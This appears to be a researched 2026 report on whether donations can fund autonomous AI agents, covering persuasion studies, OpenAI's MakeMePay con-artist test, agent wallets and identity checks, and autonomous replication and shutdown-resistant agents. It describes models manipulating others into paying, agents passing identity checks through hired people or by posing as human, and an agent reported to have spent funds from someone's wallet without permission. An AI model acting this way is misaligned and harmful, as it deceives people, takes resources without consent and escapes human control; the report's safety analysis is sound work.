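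*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment with a charity's chatbot, found that people with favourable attitudes to AI did not give significantly more than people with unfavourable ones. But the result was close to the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.07), so a small effect is still possible.

There is also little evidence that giving an agent a name and a life story, as iLands does, increases donations. Despite its title, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was about gifts to an animal rescue charity. Researchers secretly typed the chatbot's scripted replies. They asked 76 students how much of a $10 raffle prize they would donate if they won. Students pledged no more with a chatbot called Benji that said it loved animals than with one that had no name, and they had a worse opinion of Benji. But 82% of the students pledged the whole $10,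 which left little room for Benji to increase donations.

A clear beneficiary may help more. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment in which 345 people read an appeal for a sick girl, written in the first or third person, from a human or an AI fundraiser. They could donate up to 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money. According to the abstract of *Artificial intelligence versus human fundraisers* (2025), the choice of first or third person affected giving by changing how much empathy readers felt, but not when it was unclear who needed the help. Emails from iLands agents often leave this unclear, since the money might benefit the agent, its owner or the company.

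### Gifts to the machine itself

Two studies come close to testing a gift to an AI. *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* (2022) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other has to accept it. The researchers asked people how much of 1,000 yen (about $8.70) they would give to another participant or to a robot that was low on charge. The question was hypothetical, and a robot has no obvious use for yen. The game would be more realistic now with an AI agent that pays for its own computing.

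*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the closer test, examined whether a short lesson on how language models work makes people harder to persuade. In December 2025, the researchers assigned each of 274 American adults to one of three scenarios. In one, an agent built on GPT-4o asked for a donation to Save the Children. In another, it tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third was about booking a hotel. Participants could pay up to $100 in imaginary money, which the researchers told them to treat as real.

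Among people who had not taken the lesson, 32.4% paid the agent that had no cause. That was only about a dozen people, so the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 50%. Across the whole study, the odds that someone paid this agent were 0.15 times the odds that someone gave to the charity, Save the Children. If that ratio held among people who had not taken the lesson, about three quarters of them would have given to the charity.

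One participant, who had taken the lesson, paid the agent because "the model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out", which is closer to making an investment, or falling for a scam, than to giving a gift. The agent didn't ask for help with its own running costs, so the study can't show whether people feel sorry for a machine that is about to run out of money.

Researchers could easily run a proper test by repeating the canvasser experiment and letting some participants choose between keeping the £1 and giving it to the agent for its server bill.

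### MakeMePay

Fan and colleagues took their no-cause scenario from MakeMePay, OpenAI's test of how well a model manipulates. Two models talk to each other. One plays a con artist and is told to get the other to make a payment. The other plays the "mark", who has just received $100 and should use it rationally.

The test produces two scores:

payment rate = conversations with a payment / all conversations

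extraction rate = dollars paid / ($100 × number of conversations)

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a test in which each model playing a con artist had 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o, which played the mark. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, the highest rate of any model. OpenAI's deep research system obtained the largest share of the available money, 21%. GPT-4.5 succeeded more often because it asked for less: "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." If every payment had been $3, it would have obtained only 1.7% of the money.

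Asking for so little could suit an agent with low costs, since $3 would run the average iLands agent for 13 days. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) had models try to extract money from each other in a similar game and also found that small, step-by-step requests worked best. The models were generally better at resisting such requests than at getting money through them.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer MakeMePay scores. In April 2025, it moved persuasion out of the framework it uses to assess dangerous abilities (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Others still use the test. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) ran it with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models as con artists, and had some of the marks follow psychologists' models of how people change their beliefs.

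The mark's instructions can largely decide the result. In the public version, the UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, the user can choose a "guarded" mark, which is told not to give money away for any reason, or a "generous" one, which aims to give it away as soon as possible. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a simulation of a marketplace scam, buyers with a credulous persona paid in 227 of 255 conversations (89%). The GPT model in the study got money from all 30 of its credulous buyers and from none of the 30 with another persona. Grok refused to run the scam, so a low score can mean that a model is unwilling rather than unpersuasive.

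A simulated donor is useful for comparing models or tactics cheaply, as long as the donor stays the same. It can't show how many people would pay, because it has no living expenses, can't leave an email unopened, and isn't spending its own money when it gives from the $100.

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, 57% of the simulated marks paid when GPT-4.5 was the con artist. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o with human participants, and 32.4% paid. They concluded that MakeMePay may overestimate how easily people give in, but part of the gap may come from GPT-4o being less persuasive. The shares of money taken were also much closer. The people who paid gave $60.82 on average, or $19.70 for every person asked, which was 19.7% of the money available. The best con artist in OpenAI's test got 21%. Since the human participants were spending imaginary money, people may well give much less of their real money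 than either figure suggests.

### Why people give

The motive with the most experimental support is concern for the people a charity helps, but an agent that needs money for itself can't appeal to it. The evidence for other motives comes mostly from real cases, where motives are hard to tell apart. The table ranks the motives roughly by how much money they seem to have brought in.

| Motive | Main evidence | Would it survive repetition? |
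|---|---|---|
| Profit | People sent memecoins to Truth Terminal to promote them | Only while buyers expect prices to rise |
| Amusement | Andreessen found Truth Terminal hilarious | Yes, if the agent stays funny |
| Curiosity | Earendel's buyers paid far above the minimum; Bronsdon bought an $8 essay | Rarely |
| Sympathy | AI Village donors left affectionate messages | Perhaps, if donors keep in touch with the agent |
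| Belief that the AI has interests | One Village donor wrote of kinship with "anything that thinks" | Yes, but few people seem to act on it |

Most of the money came from people seeking profit, since the sale of Truth Terminal's Fartcoin alone was worth about $25 million. This money is also the least like a gift, and an unknown agent can't offer promotion in return.

Amusement can be a lasting motive for giving, since people pay entertainers again and again. But the agent has to keep producing things they enjoy, which makes the payments closer to earnings than to charity. Andreessen's $50,000 gift also makes this motive look larger than it is, because little of the other money can be attributed to amusement.

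Curiosity is the motive that depends most on novelty, so it can lead to an agent's first sale but is unlikely to lead to its tenth. Someone who has bought one essay about life as an AI agent has little reason to buy a second, and each new agent that makes the same offer is less interesting than the last.

Sympathy could last longer, because people keep supporting those they have grown fond of. But donations to the AI Village slowed sharply after three weeks, even though viewers could still talk to the agents. Sympathy also runs out easily when many agents appeal to the same person, as when Jeff Sebo got about 40 emails in a week.

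People who believe that AI systems have interests have the best reason to donate repeatedly, because an agent has new costs every day. But there is very little evidence that anyone has donated for this reason. The Village donor who wrote of kinship gave to Doctors Without Borders rather than to the agents. Someone who wanted to help AIs for their own sake would also have to choose among more than 77,000 active agents on iLands alone, and might reasonably decide that the one that emailed them needs the money no more than the others.

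## Could human donors remove the first-income barrier?

To support itself, an agent has to get a first balance, be able to spend it, and earn enough to continue. Donors can easily provide the first balance. They can help with spending only if they offer more than money, and their gifts have rarely led to lasting income.

A small case from 2026 shows how little a first balance can achieve. In August, a developer in Poland gave an agent a wallet holding 21.5 USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar per unit, and told it to pay for itself. The developer reported in *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, that the wallet held 22.61 USDC after a month. The agent had therefore made $1.11, while its server cost about $10 a day. The developer described the shortfall as roughly 125 times, but a full month of server costs at that rate would be about 270 times what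 the agent made. The wallet still had money in it only because the developer was paying for the server separately, as the original $21.50 would have covered about two days.

The other agent had $4.49 left of its original $10 when a stranger sent it $1 through the tipping site Buy Me a Coffee. In *I Just Got My First $1 Donation. Here's Why I Cried*, published by Baireddy, the agent treats the dollar as proof that it is "a business", although the money came from a donor rather than a customer. By the agent's estimate, $4.49 would pay for another 150 to 200 steps, so the dollar paid for between 33 and 45.

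The table compares these two cases with the main episodes since 2015.

| Episode | Sum | Payer | Holder | Human help | Later income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Plantoid, 2015 | $3.38 by November | online tippers | presumably the art collective | construction and upkeep | unclear |
| HustleGPT, 2023 | $100, then about $1,315 | Fall, then followers | Fall | every action outside the chat | $130, mostly advertising |
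| Truth Terminal, 2024 | $50,000 | Andreessen | Ayrey | every action, choice of posts | donated tokens, some sold for about $25 million |
| AI Village, 2025 | $1,984 | 26 supporters | two charities | accounts, logins, advice | $126 from a shop |
| AI Village, 2026 | $510 | 17 donors | one charity | approval of messages, some advice | none recorded |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | $50,000 | owner | agent's wallet | set-up, restart after a crash | fees from a token that fans made |
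| sami, 2026 | $600, then about $1,770 | not identified | unclear | unclear | $50 in 79 days |
| Earendel, 2026 | $50 | owner | unclear | publicity, bot checks | $880 in a week |
| Felix, 2026 | $1,000 | owner | owner's company | approvals, card payments | $177,417 by about the end of March |
| Baireddy's agent | $10, then $1 | unclear, then a stranger | unclear | unclear | none reported |
| Polish developer's agent, 2026 | $21.50 | owner | agent's wallet | server bill | $1.11 in a month |
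| iLands agents, 2026 | $3 to $10 each in credits | the company | the company's database | email and payment links | $283 in publicised payments to all agents |

### Getting a first balance

The first money usually came from an owner or a company. Strangers mostly gave to agents that were already running, which is hard to avoid because an agent with no money can't ask for any. Even Andreessen's grant went to a bot whose computing Ayrey had presumably been paying for.

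But the first-income barrier hardly exists for sums of around $10. The first funder can keep an agent moderately active on a cheap model for a week for about a dollar, and plenty of people are willing to pay that. Owners registered more than 18,000 automatons within days of the software's release, and iLands gives credits to every new agent.

Larger sums are harder to get without fame or a rich owner. The Polish developer was asking for $8,000 to continue the experiment for six months, including $3,000 for servers and models and $2,500 for the developer's own time. Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, had just turned down a request for $18,000, and a crypto funding group had refused $200 for a different project. Two refusals are weak evidence. Even a successful application would have paid a person to study an agent, as the AI Village's backers do, rather than giving the agent its own money.

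It is also unclear how much a larger sum helps. Earendel turned $50 into $880, while sami used up about $2,370 and earned $50. The two agents that started with $50,000 later got their money from memecoins, and that income had more to do with fame than with spending the $50,000 well. Felix did best with $1,000. Once it had much more than that, neither Felix nor its owner could think of a use for investors' money. The cases differ too much to settle the question, but none shows an agent gaining a steady supply of customers by spending money.

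### Being able to spend it

A donor can send money to an agent's wallet, but the agent can't own it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and generally hold its developers, deployers or operators liable for what it does. Unless the donor or the platform's terms say otherwise, the money most likely belongs to the person who runs the agent, though no court seems to have decided the question.

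A gift to a pet raises a similar problem. A dog can't own money, so someone who wants to pay for its care can give the money to its owner and hope the owner spends it on the dog, or set up a trust whose trustee is legally required to do so. American states have laws that allow such trusts for animals. There seems to be no equivalent for software, so someone who gives $20 to keep an agent running mostly has to rely on the goodwill of its owner or platform.

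PawLogic, the company behind iLands, said in its press release *iLands launches* (2026) that an agent "keeps its earnings". This means that credits stay on the agent's balance in the platform's books. It doesn't give the agent a claim it could take to court if the company changed the rules.

Companies that handle ordinary money usually have to know who their customers are, so at some point an agent needs a person's account, even when it uses a product designed for agents. *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experimental wallet that Visa's crypto team released in November. An American cardholder enters their card details and confirms a one-time code with their bank. Visa then adds the agent's public key to a directory, which businesses can use to check where a request came from. In effect, the agent passes the identity check because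 a person with a bank account has already passed one.

Smaller platforms have similar rules. On AskMagnus, a forecasting site, agents can earn a share of a reward pool, which is 10% of the early money raised in a market. But according to AskMagnus' *How Agents Earn*, nobody can withdraw an agent's rewards until a human owner has claimed the agent, and the money then goes to the owner's wallet. So an unclaimed agent can't use its rewards to pay for its next step, however well it forecasts. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an operator called Andy who put an agent on seven job boards for AI agents in one night. It reports that when the boards do pay, the money ultimately goes to a bank account the owner controls.

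Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, classed businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic group IC3, explains that financial regulation has therefore applied mainly where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money or back. An agent that receives stablecoins from a donor and spends them with a company that accepts them may never need to make that exchange. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, among the companies that take cryptocurrency.

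Other people can usually stop an agent from spending donated money. The stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so to enforce sanctions. The company that hosts the agent can also turn it off, however much money is in the agent's wallet.

How much control the agent has depends on the arrangement. An account in the owner's name is the simplest, because it passes identity checks and almost every company will accept payment from it. But the money then belongs to the owner, who can lose interest and stop paying for the agent, as Fall did with HustleGPT.

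A wallet can divide control between an agent and its owner. *Agentic wallet contracts*, from the documentation for the TON blockchain, describes a design in which the agent has an operator key that can spend only what is in its own wallet. The owner has a separate key, which the agent never sees, and can cancel the operator key at any time. The agent can pay its own bills, and the owner can step in if it starts giving everything away. This creates a risk for donors, because the owner can also stop the agent from using their gifts.

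A foundation is a legal person, so it can own money, sign contracts and be sued. Its officers normally have to follow its stated purposes, which gives donors more protection than one person's promise. But people still control the spending, as they do at Truth Terminal's foundation. Setting one up would also be impractical for an agent with $10.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving agents a limited legal personality, so that people could sue them and courts could fine them or make them carry insurance. The paper warns that people might use such agents to escape blame for harm. It prefers letting the authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while the people who deploy or profit from the agent remain liable.

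This suggests that a donor could help an agent more by lending it a verified account than by sending it money. Felix could take card payments because Eliason supplied the keys. But lending an account is a much bigger favour than giving $10, because the lender may have to answer for whatever the agent does with it.

### Earning enough to continue

When iLands had 27,000 agents that each used 23 cents of credits a day, running them all cost about $6,200 a day. Covering this would have taken about 780 payments a day the size of Bronsdon's $8. By 23 October the company counted 77,508 active agents, according to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*. At the same average cost, they would need more than 2,200 such payments a day.

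If donors give D dollars a day in total and N agents ask, the average agent receives D/N. The table shows the result if donors give $1,000 a day, far more than iLands agents are known to have received.

| Agents asking | Average gifts per agent per day | Share of a 23-cent daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.00 | 435% |
| 4,348 | $0.23 | 100% |
| 27,000 | $0.037 | 16% |
| 77,508 | $0.013 | 6% |

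If donors split $365,000 a year equally among 77,508 agents asking for money, an agent that started with $3 would last 13.8 days instead of 13. In practice, a few popular agents would receive plenty and most would get nothing.

Total gifts could rise with the number of agents, since more agents reach more people and attract more press coverage. But each recipient has limited attention. Koebler noted that some of the emails to Jeff Sebo arrived within half an hour of each other. Suppose a recipient will read four appeals a week. If four agents write that week, the recipient reads them all, but if 40 write, each has a one in ten chance of being read. Total gifts could even fall, because an annoyed recipient can now block every iLands agent at once.

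Paying customers could provide a steadier income, because a business that needs work done will often need it again. The Polish developer's agent seems to have been good enough at the work. It had entered 50 bounties (tasks with a prize) without a rejection and had come first twice, once against 128 people. But it never sold anything, and all its income came from bounties that people had posted.

The developer therefore looked for buyers on x402, a payment system that lets software pay for online services. On 21 August its registry had 15,155 listings, which had taken in about $32,000 over 30 days. One gift card service received 68% of that. The rest averaged 68 cents each, and the median listing made two cents a month. On another marketplace, OpenTask, 290 agents were offering services, and nobody had signed a contract with any of them.

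Andy's agent completed 192 tasks on one job board and was credited with winning all of them, but earned $0. Voidly, which processes payments between agents, published its own ledger in *The State of the Agentic Economy*. Automated monitoring and tests accounted for 95.5% of the $145 in total payments. The remaining 2,241 payments totaled $6.47, or about 0.3 cents each.

In most of these markets, software buys from software, so they need people to keep putting money in, as iLands does. Earendel and Felix earned more by selling directly to people.

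### Paying for copies

An agent that covers its costs can keep running, but it needs a surplus to pay for a copy of itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines break-even as the point where expected revenue equals the cost of models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Call the copy's starting balance K. With a daily income r and a daily cost c, the agent needs

K / (r − c) days to save for one copy, if r is greater than c.

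An agent that costs 50 cents a day and earns 60 cents saves 10 cents a day, so it can give a copy $10 after 100 days. If every copy does equally well, the number of agents doubles every 100 days. If each copy needs $15 to last until its first income, the number doubles every 150 days.

Donors could pay for copies directly and save the agent the wait, but copies with the same appeal compete for the same donors. If an agent costs 50 cents a day to run and its followers give it 60 cents, it has 10 cents to spare. If a copy takes half of those gifts, both agents are 20 cents a day short. When each agent costs c dollars a day to run, gifts of D dollars a day can keep at most D/c agents running, however many copies the donors help to start. To grow beyond that, the agents need new donors or customers.

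To survive as a group, agents also have to make copies faster than people shut them down, according to the paper. If each agent makes one copy every 100 days, hosting companies can stop the growth by closing agents' accounts after an average of 100 days. More money would let the agents copy themselves faster but would not make them harder to find.

### Tests of replication and "unstoppable" agents

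RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's 2025 test of the abilities needed for autonomous replication, treats money as a means of obtaining computing power. According to Allen and colleagues' summary, models succeeded at many of the component tasks, such as setting up servers with a cloud provider and writing programs that spread themselves. They could not complete the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity verification. A donation would not have fixed this directly, because paying a company does not satisfy its identity checks.

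The models in that study are now old, and the institute has since reported progress on several of these abilities. Allen and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. A better model still won't have a passport, but it may be better at finding a company that doesn't ask for one, or at deceiving a company that does.

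An agent could also use a cash gift to pay a person to open the account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a platform called RentaHuman. If an agent could also hire someone to handle an identity check, the gift would help it get past the obstacle that stopped the models in RepliBench. The first donor would then matter more than one would expect from the agent's small running costs.

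Allen and colleagues worry about what they call "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape and copy itself. In a decentralised system, no company can suspend such an agent or reverse its payments. If no human directs its transactions, it is also unclear whom the law would treat as the operator. They suggest building limits into the infrastructure, such as spending caps and automatic suspension of agents that spend unusually fast. They leave open how anyone would reliably detect and stop an agent that had escaped these controls.

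None of the agents in the table of episodes was close to unstoppable. Truth Terminal, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* counts as a partial example, needed Ayrey for every payment. According to the paper, most similar projects depend on a single source of income, usually a memecoin. A gift would be most dangerous if it went to an agent that could already get accounts and copy itself and lacked only money, but no such agent is publicly known.

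### Is money a weak barrier or a strong one?

One argument that money is a weak barrier is that an agent needs very little of it and plenty of owners will provide it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent can support itself by being profitable at one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time, and that falling costs make this easier. The paper cites Luis Benavides, who reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is over $28 a day, about three times the cost of the hypothetical agent on Claude Fable 5.2.

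An agent may also obtain resources without consent. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI agent that could not get free test currency for a task spent some from another person's wallet without permission.

The best reply is that a method can stop working long before the agent has saved much. Publishing posts in bulk depends on websites that tolerate it, and one site banned samiopenlife's account after about 30 days of posting. Cheap models also reduce an agent's running costs but don't make it good at earning. An agent with enough money to run for months can still run out before it finds a customer.

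The opposite view is that money is a strong barrier because hardly any agent has overcome it. Felix is the only agent in the table that clearly earned much more from sales than it cost, and it had a lot of help from its well-known owner. The Polish developer's agent did competent work and still made less than 4 cents a day. If competent work doesn't sell, a larger gift only means the agent runs out of money later.

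One counterargument is that the record mostly shows the limits of early agents and early markets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents struggle with freelance work, but Anthropic now lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Agents could also earn more by pretending to be human, since many outlets and customers refuse work from an AI. And autonomous replication depends on the most successful agents, not the average one. If only one in 10,000 of iLands' active agents could support itself and pay for copies, that would still be about eight agents.

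Overall, the need for a starting balance is a weak barrier, and donors or owners have already removed it for tens of thousands of agents. Verified accounts and repeat customers are much harder to get. Better models will probably weaken those barriers too, but by doing better work and getting round identity checks more skilfully rather than through donations.

### Missing failures

The record probably makes agents look more successful than they are. Journalists wrote about Felix because it made money, while agents that stop after two weeks rarely get coverage. iLands features 20 agents, about one in 3,900 of those active in October, and only eight of the 20 have a reported payment or sale.

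Published accounts of failure are also a biased sample. An agent that can write has a reason to describe its poverty, because the story may bring in money. Baireddy's agent wrote about its shrinking balance, sami's accounts ended with a set of essays for sale, and the Polish developer's report was an application for $8,000. Agents that failed at programming or trading are less likely to have left a readable account.

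Some successes may also go unreported, as Sigil Wen suggested, and an owner who was breaking a platform's rules would have a further reason to keep quiet. A few such agents could exist unnoticed, but they are unlikely to be common on x402, because its registry includes failed listings and the median there was two cents a month.

Counts like this are more useful than individual stories because they include everyone who tried. The Polish developer planned to repeat the x402 count monthly for a year, using the same method, after finding that earlier counts had been published only once. iLands could provide better evidence than anyone else by publishing how many of its agents have ever received outside money, how much they received, and how many were paid a second time.

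### Giving a test agent its first funds

A test of autonomous replication can reasonably give the agent some money at the start. Owners often fund their agents, so a model that fails only because it starts with nothing may look safer than it is. A test that provides this money measures only how the agent spends and earns once it has some.

A test should use realistic amounts, because the results of giving each agent $50,000 would apply only to agents with very rich donors. Most of the owners in the table gave between $10 and $1,000, so a test could compare agents that start with $10, $100 and $1,000. If agents with more money earn more per day, lack of funds is at least part of what prevents them from earning. If they only last longer, something else is preventing them.

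Identity checks need separate treatment, because testers who supply a verified bank account or a cloud account have probably removed the harder obstacle. They could run each model with and without such an account, and record each time a person solved a bot check, approved a message or restarted the agent.

The testers should also keep the experiment quiet while it runs, so that it doesn't attract fans as buyers, as Earendel's did. Any payment above the asking price should count as a gift, and so should any purchase by someone who knows about the test. Repeat orders from customers who don't know about it are much better evidence that the agent can support itself.

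Finally, a test needs many agents. If one agent in 100 can find a steady income, a test with ten agents has only about a 10% chance of including a success, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 agents. Giving each of those 300 agents $50 would cost $15,000, less than a third of what Andreessen gave to one.
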